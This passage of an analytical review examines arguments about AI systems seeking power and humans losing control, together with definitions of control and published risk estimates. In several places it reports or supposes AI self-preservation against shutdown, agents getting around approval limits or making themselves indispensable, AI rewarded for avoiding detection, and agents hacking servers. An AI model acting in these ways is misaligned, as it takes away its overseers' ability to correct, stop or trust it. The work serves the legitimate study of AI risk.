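| Some AI systems use that influence for aims people don't share, for a time | Needed | Needed | Needed | |
| People lose control for good, perhaps to systems that treat them well | Needed | | Needed | Needed |
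| People lose control for good to systems with other aims | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. It doesn't require any system to have hostile aims, so someone who expects developers to solve alignment can still expect people to lose control permanently. None of the four premises implies that people would fail to notice this loss.

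The argument also doesn't settle which AI systems would win, even if all four premises are true. A system with different aims would have to compete with other AI systems as well as with people, and the more capable party might be an AI that people can trust.

### The skills that win influence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton compare AI to electricity in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades but doubt that it will leave people far behind at every important skill. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

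They argue that forecasting has limits because some events are unpredictable however hard anyone thinks about them. If nobody with the available data could call more than 80% of close elections correctly, and a good team already called 78%, a superintelligence could gain at most two percentage points. In chess, by contrast, more calculation keeps leading to better moves.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing pushed them towards the best possible forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people think with tools, including AI. That's a good answer as long as the person adds something to what the tool can do alone. In chess, people hardly do any more, and it would be odd to count a grandmaster's results with an engine as a human ability.

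Persuasion is easier to test. In a randomised trial of online debates by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), the AI model GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponents and was more persuasive than human debaters in about 64% of the debates that didn't end in a tie. But changing someone's opinion in a short debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction.

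Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both skills, influence has other sources. A company with better products and more money can dominate an industry without predicting elections. A small advantage also adds up for a system that negotiates thousands of contracts at once.

These critics also accept that AI can do long stretches of technical work. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. It therefore looks likely that some systems will exceed people at influential skills, though not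 necessarily at all of them or soon.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire for power. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that evolution gave some social animals a drive to dominate because it helped them survive and reproduce. They saw no reason to expect the same drive in machines, however intelligent, because machines didn't evolve that way.

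Russell replies that a machine can have a reason to seek power without any drive for it. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The purchasing agent has a reason to get around its €50,000 approval limit, because it can miss a good price while waiting for the manager. Systems with very different goals have similar reasons to gain resources and avoid interference, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

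An AI that has a reason to seek power may have better reasons not to. In a later essay, Carlsmith admitted that some of his earlier work was too vague about the step from having such a reason to acting on it. He set out several conditions for an AI to seek power against people's wishes. It has to make plans and act on them, and it has to consider plans to seek power in this way. It also has to care about outcomes far enough in the future for the power to be useful. Finally, the plan has to be better, by the AI's own standards, than its best alternative.

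Carlsmith illustrated the last condition with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, abandon her normal life and risk prison, and she may like her job. His framework can be put as a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance of success, *G* the value of the power gained, *F* the cost of failing, *C* how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do, and *S* the value of carrying on as normal. Seeking power is then worthwhile for it if

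*pG* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *C* > *S*.

With *G* and *F* at 100, *C* at 20 and *S* at 10, seeking power is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.65. An AI that puts its chance of success at 50% will keep doing its job. If it becomes more capable and its estimate rises to 95%, it will try to seize power, even though its aims haven't changed. Good behaviour from a weaker system is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

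LeCun's objection is in effect that *G* will be close to zero. Developers might achieve this with systems that care only about the task in front of them and finish it in ten minutes. It is harder with a system that helps a company grow over five years, because money and influence are useful for that. Developers can also raise *C* by training the AI to dislike deception, or lower *p* by limiting what it can do. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions about planning and goals, but he is much less sure whether seeking power would be worth it to them. In the classic argument, a superintelligence could take over so easily that neither failure nor its scruples would matter much. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid that situation.

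*p* could also rise quickly. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that the danger will grow rapidly around the time AI can replace large parts of human intellectual work. AI systems would then do much of the work of controlling other AI systems.

### Selection without intent

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) answered LeCun differently, with an argument that doesn't require any AI system to want power. Natural selection works wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Commercial AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies release different models, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever sells.

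Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends that. He gives the example of two companies, one that tells its AI not to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get *caught* breaking the law. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it.

A small advantage in growth can make unscrupulous purchasing agents the majority, even if nobody intends this and no agent changes its aims. Suppose that 1% of agents are unscrupulous, and that the ratio of unscrupulous to scrupulous agents grows by 10% each month. After *n* months, the ratio is (1/99) × 1.1^*n*, which passes 1 after 49 months, or about four years.

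But selection can also make a population more docile, as it did with dogs. In a simplified form of the Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to show that selection isn't limited to biology, the average of a trait *z* changes each generation by Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, where *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves and *w̄* is the average of *w*. If *z* is unscrupulousness and customers drop any agent they catch cheating, the covariance can be negative, in which case the trait becomes rarer.

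The direction of selection depends on what customers can see. Hendrycks noted that an AI can spread by being useful or only appearing useful, and selection favours both alike unless somebody checks. He also expected companies to check less after months without needing to correct anything. His argument gives good reason to worry about bad behaviour that is profitable and hard to detect, but it is less convincing for behaviour that customers dislike and can easily spot.

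### From capability to power

The most important claim in *AI as Normal Technology* is that capability and power are different things. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quoted Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence hide this distinction. In their view, an AI system's power is limited mostly from outside, by budgets, laws, approval procedures and institutions that are slow to change. The purchasing agent, for example, can't raise its own €50,000 limit by becoming more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

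Narayanan and Kapoor also see a long delay between a new capability and its effects on society. Somebody has to build a product, users have to learn it, and organisations have to change how they work. Air traffic control in the United States still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the drawbacks of not modernising it. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because they think a system that improves its own design can't remove such obstacles. Kapoor similarly said in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems can't wield real power without choices made by people and institutions.

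But people may make those choices. As Gwern argued, waiting for approval is slow and expensive, which gives the directors a reason to raise the limit to €200,000. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, expects profit and the race between the United States and China to remove such obstacles faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in *Import AI 458* (2026), writing that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects.

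Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither an AI breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change how convincing people find their view. Their position depends on how fast organisations hand over decisions to AI, so the relevant evidence is how many payments, appointments and contracts AI systems handle without human approval.

Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from AI systems that can act without being adopted. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter acknowledged that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. The newsletter was discussing people who misuse AI, but an AI system working against its overseers would be in much the same position, because it could use stolen passwords without anyone deciding to give it access.

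Their distinction therefore shows that influence doesn't follow automatically from capability, though it may still follow because people often have reasons to hand it over. They usually do so one permission at a time, which at least gives them many chances to stop.

### Trade, avoidance and indifference

Powerful parties don't always use their power against weaker ones. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves could easily eat young gelada monkeys, but they mostly leave them alone and hunt rodents among the herd. People protect bees because they need them for pollination, avoid jellyfish rather than trying to wipe them out, and hardly think about plankton. An AI with other aims might similarly find it easier to trade with people or stay out of their way than to fight them. Greater ability makes all three options easier.

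Economists have a more general argument for trade, called comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at everything, both can gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. The principle guarantees that some price exists at which both sides benefit, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, but few people would pay enough for that to cover its feed.

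Indifference can be as dangerous as hostility. People had nothing against the many rainforest species they drove to extinction, but they wanted the land. Most species survive contact with humans, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the more relevant cases are the species that lived where people wanted to build or farm.

These arguments make catastrophe less certain but do little to show that people would stay in control. The wolves could start attacking the young geladas, and people could stop protecting bees if they found another way to pollinate crops. In each case, the stronger party decides. A world in which AI systems treat people well because people are useful to them would be far better than extinction, but people would still have lost control of it.

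### Taking influence back

Even if AI systems gain a lot of influence, people might be able to reverse it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and without a scientific breakthrough. They would rely on familiar engineering methods, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs, monitoring what it does and building in ways to shut it down. These methods work well when a system makes mistakes, but they have been tested much less against a system that looks for ways around them.

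LeCun expects defences to improve along with threats. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from an interview. In this reconstruction, an AI trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will block it like a spam filter. He also argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting advantage. This is a serious answer to the idea of a single dominant AI, but it depends on the assistants being on people's side, and assistants trained in similar ways might share the same faults.

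The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Aguirre have both argued that people could not keep control of superintelligence. Yampolskiy compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a century or more. His comparison shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety, and nobody can guarantee the safety of bridges either.

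Whether an irreversible failure is nearly certain in the long run depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of one is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the risk starts at 1% but halves each year as people learn, the chance of never having one is about 98%. Yampolskiy would say the risk won't fall like that, because the systems keep improving and can change themselves, while LeCun would say people fix problems as they go. Neither has shown how fast safety will improve compared with capability.

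People would also need to be able to do without the system. The oven firm can take back its purchasing because it still has buyers who know the work, but a firm that had dismissed all its buyers years ago would find this much harder. Carlsmith worries about a broader version of this problem, in which people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrain them succeed. He thinks people may avoid giving any single AI the ability to take over easily, but he expects this broader vulnerability to be much harder to avoid if development continues.

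### Evidence and personal estimates

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform people at important skills. The next two steps were that there would be strong incentives to build such systems (80%) and that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive to use (40%). The last three were that some systems would seek power in ways that caused over $1 trillion of damage (65%), that this would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power (40%), and that this loss would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 5% chance that all six hold.

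The two 40% figures, one for how hard alignment is and the other for whether people could contain the failures, have the most room to rise. Doubling both would quadruple the result to about 20%. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They covered only active loss of control, in which a system works against oversight, not the passive kind, in which people stop exercising oversight.

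Three reviewers separately scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They chose from "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. If most scores were "caution", the property counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the result. If most were "reasonable", it counted as highly plausible or highly implausible.

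In one of the studies, Lynch and colleagues (2025) staged emergencies in which 16 models faced being shut down, and found that the models acted to preserve themselves. The reviewers rated the study "caution" on all three questions about self-preservation. In the scenarios, harmful action was the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

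Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. They called self-copying speculative because the two studies of it had conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible. Only one study scored well enough to support a stronger verdict, and it found evidence against situational awareness. Overall, they judged that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible".

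They warned that this describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is low. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, and responsible researchers can't test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. The scoring is also strict, because studies that each earned mostly "caution" could never raise a property above weakly plausible, however many of them agreed. More generous scoring would make agency and deception highly plausible, while stricter scoring would make most of the properties speculative. On the other hand, Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

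Some prominent researchers are much more worried than "weakly plausible" might suggest. *Forbes Australia* reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". At the same event, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. In December 2024, Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026. He also considered current models low-risk.

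These are personal judgements about different things. Carlsmith's figure was for a permanent loss of power by 2070, Hubinger's was for extinction within ten years, and Christiano gave no number for "high". Similar percentages can also imply very different annual risks. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, but over the 48 years from 2022 to 2070 it is about 0.2% a year.

Expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts of its effects, either. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Kapoor has pointed out that radiologists are still in demand. That one poor forecast is a reason not to treat Hinton's figure as a calculation, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about superintelligence.

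Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several AI models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk and the reasoning behind them. Of these conclusions, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI could do at the time. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

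## What it means to be in control, and to lose control

LeCun and Yampolskiy need some agreement on what control is before they can settle whether people would recover control of an AI system. A shepherd can control a flock without steering any single sheep, and a driver on ice may have no control of the car even with both hands on the wheel.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues found that even long works on losing control rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Being able to choose the goals counts as much as being able to achieve them. Outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, don't count as controlled, and neither do outcomes reached by luck, such as winning the lottery.

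This definition doesn't require control over anything. Chin and colleagues point out that a farmer who can't cook stays hungry however good his harvest is. Control is also relative to a person or group and to a goal. If a delivery driver skids off the road, he has lost control of his van, but his company can send another one and still deliver on time. If he steals the parcels to sell them, he is still in control, but the company has lost it. So "humanity loses control" is incomplete until someone specifies which people lose control, and of what.

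### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control needs. The first is the ability to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A parliament that can't form a majority and a patient in a coma have both lost this ability. A milder failure is to cling to a goal that no longer makes sense, as when a tourist refuses to leave a blocked road and misses his flight. An AI system can cause the same failure if it is expensive to redirect. If the oven firm's directors want to make smaller ovens, but the purchasing agent has signed three-year contracts for large motors, they can announce the new goal but can't act on it.

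To stay in control, people must also see what is happening, decide what to do and intervene in time, and any of these steps can fail. The purchasing manager might read a log that lists prices but doesn't show which suppliers are close to bankruptcy. She might see the problem but be unable to choose between a dozen remedies before the deadline. Or she might choose the right order to cancel, but cancel it an hour after the lorry has left. In 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

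Control also requires variety, meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever happens. A heating system needs enough power for a blizzard, but it will fail no matter how powerful it is if it measures the temperature only once a year.

Finally, the parts of an organisation need compatible goals. Chin and colleagues describe a company in which one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output. They also imagine a driver who earns a bonus for scanning parcels at the right address, scans them there, and then keeps them. Aligning an AI system is a special case of this requirement, in which one of the parts is a machine.

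These requirements trade off against one another. Rules that keep a part aligned also limit how it can respond, so the purchasing agent can miss a good price while it waits for approval. Chin and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which tighter control at one level reduces control at a higher one. For example, managers who dictate every step to their engineers may keep them from finding the solutions they were hired to find.

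The definition has a gap, because people can satisfy it by wanting less. If an AI system gradually taught people to want only what it left for them to achieve, they would still set and reach goals, so they would count as being in control. Chin and colleagues treat a change of goals as a failure when the new goals undermine higher ones, as when someone who still wants a peaceful society joins an extremist group. That test can't detect a change in the highest goals.

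### Ashby's law

The requirement of variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics. Under his law of requisite variety (1956), having a fixed number of responses limits what anyone can achieve.

Suppose 64 kinds of supply problem can hit the oven firm and the manager has 8 standard responses. The law assumes that if she uses the same response to two different problems, she gets two different outcomes. She has to use at least one response for 8 or more problems, because using each for only 7 would cover just 56. Those 8 or more problems all lead to different outcomes, so at least 8 outcomes remain possible however she matches responses to problems. She therefore can't guarantee any single outcome, such as having exactly 200 motors in stock on Monday.

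In general, with *D* kinds of disturbance and *R* responses, at least *D*/*R* outcomes remain possible. Doubling her responses to 16 would reduce the minimum to 4, and she would need 64 to guarantee a single outcome.

One response can often deal with many different moves, so Ashby's law doesn't show that a simple overseer can't restrain a system that can do far more things than they can. If a manager cancels an order, the firm doesn't buy the goods, whether the order was a typing error, a fraud or part of a clever scheme. An off switch works in the same way, as long as someone has time to use it and can live with the result. The law does show how hard it is to steer a complicated system to one precise result by answering each of its moves with a different response.

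### Competing definitions

Most published definitions of loss of control are about AI systems rather than people's goals, and they disagree about how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, required AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A country that could stop a rogue system only by turning off the national power grid for a month would meet the newer definition but arguably not the older one, because it would still have a clear path to regaining control.

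The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold for loss of control. Its wording, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Nothing harmful has to happen first, so a model with a broken off switch would qualify even if nobody ever had a reason to use the switch. Barrett and colleagues also report a view that losing control is a harm in itself, whatever the consequences.

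Some definitions set an even lower threshold. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), even a chatbot getting around one of its safeguards is technically a loss of control. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers systems that depart from their operators' rules, so an AI purchasing agent that skipped a required third price quote might count.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, worried that such vagueness would lead to both false alarms and missed warnings. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From these they derived three degrees of loss of control. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and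 is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The scheme has no category for harm that is slight but almost impossible to stop. One example is the oven firm's old spreadsheet, which keeps ordering gaskets because every attempt to stop it halts the production line. A quiet loss of control might look much like this for years. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their analysis because it is so uncertain. Leaving it out makes sense for officials planning for emergencies, but it means the three degrees mostly describe losses somebody would notice.

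In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents spent days hacking another company's servers. Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Nobody was reliably directing the agents during those days, which fits the EU's wording. Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely expensive, so the episode doesn't meet the Safety Report's 2026 definition and was probably a deviation on Apollo's scale.

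The *International AI Safety Report* also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. A system might cause an active loss by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. A passive loss, in which people stop exercising oversight, can happen because decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because nobody has much reason to check them. Researchers have paid more attention to the active kind. Either kind can be sudden or slow, and the people affected may find it hard to tell which is happening. In 1970, Good imagined a machine that recommended well-paid elderly men as its own operators. It would have actively brought about a passive loss of control, through a series of appointments that seemed reasonable to its employers.

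### Responsibility and power

Some philosophers approach control through responsibility. *Meaningful human control*, a summary, sets out two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018, during the debate over autonomous weapons. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. A purchasing agent would meet this condition if it dropped a supplier on discovering forced labour, even if nobody had thought to forbid such suppliers. Tracing requires every decision to lead back to at least one person who understands both the moral situation and the system's effects. The agent would fail this condition if its orders led back only to a manager who signed 900 a day without reading them.

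In a 2021 paper with the same main title, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. One is that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system.

Neither condition requires a person to control the machine directly. This makes them useful for fast systems, but a machine could then track human reasons perfectly even if nobody could stop it. It's also unclear whose reasons should count when directors, buyers and suppliers want different things.

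In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) starts from power instead. He distinguishes power over other people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things. One party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures a cancer may become rich, while her patients gain years of life. So even if AI systems seek power because it helps with almost any goal, it doesn't follow that people will lose theirs.

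Bales describes three ways people might lose control. Domination is illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach has power over the team, but the players have agreed to it and it serves their interests, so it isn't domination. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build a good life, which includes things like food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement leaves humanity without influence over the direction of civilisation. People with comfortable lives and no say in the future would suffer only disenfranchisement, though whether people ought to have that say is a separate question.

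Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, but his argument about domination requires AI that isn't too powerful. To gain from controlling people, an AI system must be strong enough to force them but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. A much stronger system would have little reason to control them, though it might still harm them by changing the world around them, as a dam harms fish. The scope of its goals also matters, as it did for Carlsmith, because a system that only has to advise on one share trade has no reason to steer civilisation.

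### A taxi, an operating theatre and a throne

The definitions disagree most usefully about people who have handed the work to someone else.

| | Taxi passenger | Patient under anaesthetic | Child monarch with a regent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and achieves goals | Yes, for the destination | Only goals she set beforehand | No |
| Can direct, change or stop what happens | Mostly | No | No |
| Way back to control | Any safe stopping place | Waking up, within hours | Coming of age, if the court accepts it |
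| Tracking and tracing | Both | Both, with a good surgical team | Tracing to the regent, and tracking if he rules well |
| Bales's forms of disempowerment | None | Incapacitation, briefly | Domination, if the regent rules for himself |

The taxi passenger can't reach the brake and may not know how to drive, but she picks the destination and can change it at any corner. Where she ends up also depends on how the driver interprets her. Yampolskiy illustrated this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over at the first safe place. Under what Uuk and colleagues call intention-based control, it infers that she probably needs a toilet and drives to a service station. Under delegated control, it takes her to the gym without waiting for a command,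 because it predicts that she would benefit from the exercise.

The passenger decides less as the car interprets more. Uuk and colleagues count only failures of implicit and intention-based control as loss of control. They leave out explicit control because literal obedience is unsafe, and delegated control because it already hands the decisions to the AI.

The passenger is in control only while the driver cooperates or something outside the taxi makes him cooperate. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who have to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it. The passenger has a map on her phone, several minutes to object and police who could trace the driver. Most of her control comes from arrangements outside the taxi.

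The patient has none of these. For three hours she can't set a goal, object or notice that anything is wrong, and by the EU's wording she has completely lost control of the operation. Most patients accept this because they have agreed to a particular operation, an anaesthetist watches them throughout, and the drug wears off when the supply stops. Chin and colleagues note that being unable to set goals doesn't automatically harm a comatose person. The danger is that the surgeon may find something the patient never discussed when nobody can ask her what she wants.

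Louis XV became king of France in 1715, at the age of five. The duke of Orléans governed for him as regent and let the financier John Law issue paper money on a huge scale, until the scheme collapsed in 1720. Louis came of age in 1723, at thirteen, but his old tutor, Cardinal Fleury, ran the government from 1726, and Louis did not rule without a chief minister until 1743, when he was almost 33. Until then he had formal authority, but other people had most of the real authority. A regency ends only if the people in power let it end. A child king becomes more able to govern each year, whereas people who leave decisions to an improving AI system may become less able to take them back.

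### Controlling the machine but not the result

People can control an AI system without controlling the outcomes it contributes to. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs raised the price of one book above $23 million in 2011. Each seller controlled its own program, and each program followed its pricing rule exactly, but neither seller controlled the price. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds.

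People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions after receiving 1,200 that month, about 500 of them machine-written. The editors could have rejected any one of the machine-written stories in minutes, but they couldn't keep up with the total. For several weeks they couldn't find new writers in the usual way. Chin and colleagues give similar examples of courts overwhelmed by fake evidence and journals by fake papers.

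People can also control an outcome without controlling the AI involved. The oven firm can't inspect, correct or switch off the AI that a steel mill uses to quote prices. But if there are five other mills, the firm can still reliably buy steel at a fair price. Chin and colleagues therefore don't insist that people control AI systems, as long as people control the things they care about. This kind of control would be much weaker if all six mills used the same AI model.

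Even a working off switch may not give people the result they want. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, who defined control mathematically in *Human Control* (2023), pointed out that an agent can obey every shutdown request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose keeping the purchasing agent is worth −5 to the firm and switching it off is worth 0, so a sensible director switches it off. If the agent has already taken over all the supplier records, switching it off is worth −20, and she leaves it on. She has complete control over the agent, but the firm is worse off than if it had never installed it.

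### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that people couldn't control a superintelligence. For meaningful control, he says, people need to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

Some of these properties are more demanding than others. An emergency shutdown, for example, doesn't require anyone to understand the system. An earlier research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), defined control as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when understanding and instruction have failed.

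Some agents already lack adequate boundaries and overrides. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that users in the incidents it examined could hand over authority to an agent but could hardly limit it afterwards. When they regained control, it was generally from outside, through an administrator, a second device or, in one incident, police entering an apartment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher standard, which it calls interruptibility. People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Reversal is especially difficult because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

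Aguirre argues that people couldn't have this kind of control over a superintelligence. Control is adversarial in his view, so people would be up against something faster, more strategic and more capable than themselves. He argues that even if the system were perfectly aligned, the gap in speed and complexity would make control either impossible or meaningless. He also expects companies to neglect strict controls because they are racing each other and can save money by delegating. He concludes that superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it, and that whoever built it first wouldn't control it for long.

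He illustrates the gap in speed with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company experiences 400 hours, or ten forty-hour weeks. If she thinks about a question for ten minutes, her staff wait more than eight hours for the answer. They mean well, but they can't run a business that way, so they find ways to work around her. Clark (2025) called the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435*.

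How much control she loses depends on the level of the decision. She can't manage the daily work, but suppose only ten decisions per company year need her, such as whether to close a factory. A company year lasts about a week for her, so she has to make one or two of these decisions a day, which is hard but possible. If the company ran a thousand times faster than she did, she would have under an hour for each decision.

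She could respond to a growing speed gap by making only the largest decisions herself, as long as someone could explain each choice to her honestly and in terms she understood. A perfectly aligned staff might also wait for her answer if she wanted them to. Control would then cause delays, but it would still be meaningful. Aguirre's stronger conclusion depends on complexity, and on whether any summary short enough for a person to read could contain what mattered about a superintelligence's decision.

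Aguirre's claim that control is adversarial is true of systems whose aims conflict with people's, but it needn't be true of a system willing to accept correction. Nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that reliably accepts correction, so this objection shows only that control might be possible. His argument from competition, which resembles Gwern's, also concerns what companies will do rather than what they could do. He accepts one possible technical route, in which developers use formally verified systems (those with mathematically proven properties) and expand their capabilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of present priorities.

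### When the less able party is in charge

People often govern others more capable than themselves. In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who knew far more about fighting wars. In December 2024 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, refused to change out of his jeans at the World Rapid Championship in New York. The officials, very few of whom could have beaten him at chess, left him out of the next round.

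Neither decision required being better at the other person's job. Truman didn't have to outfight MacArthur, because the rest of the army took orders from the president. The chess officials controlled the pairings, which Carlsen needed and couldn't get by playing well. Ashby's law didn't stop them, because leaving a player out has the same result whatever opening he has prepared. People can also check work they couldn't do themselves. For instance, a mathematician can use a small program to verify a proof too long for her to read.

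But Carlsen withdrew from the tournament, and within two days the chess federation had relaxed its dress code and he had agreed to return for the blitz championship. He got his way without outwitting anyone, because the federation needed him more than it needed the rule. Carey and Everitt described the same problem with an indispensable agent.

Hinton has said that the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The baby gets fed because its mother cares about it, but it can't plan its own future or replace her. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the baby has very little control. People under a well-aligned superintelligence that they couldn't correct would be in a similar position.

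These cases are limited evidence about superintelligence. The difference in ability between Truman and MacArthur was small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, and Truman had other capable generals. People might get similar help from other AI systems, as LeCun expects. They would also need to keep control of things the AI needs, such as computing power and permissions, avoid becoming dependent on it, and know when to act. Truman knew what MacArthur thought of his policy because a congressman had read out the general's letter in the House of Representatives, and anyone in the playing hall could see that Carlsen was wearing jeans.

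## How tests and monitoring can miss a loss of control

Truman and the chess officials could act because they had noticed what was happening, but people who lose control of an AI system may get no warning.

### What it takes to notice

People can notice a loss of control only if something observable changes, someone compares it with what they expected, and that person does not depend on the system itself for the evidence.

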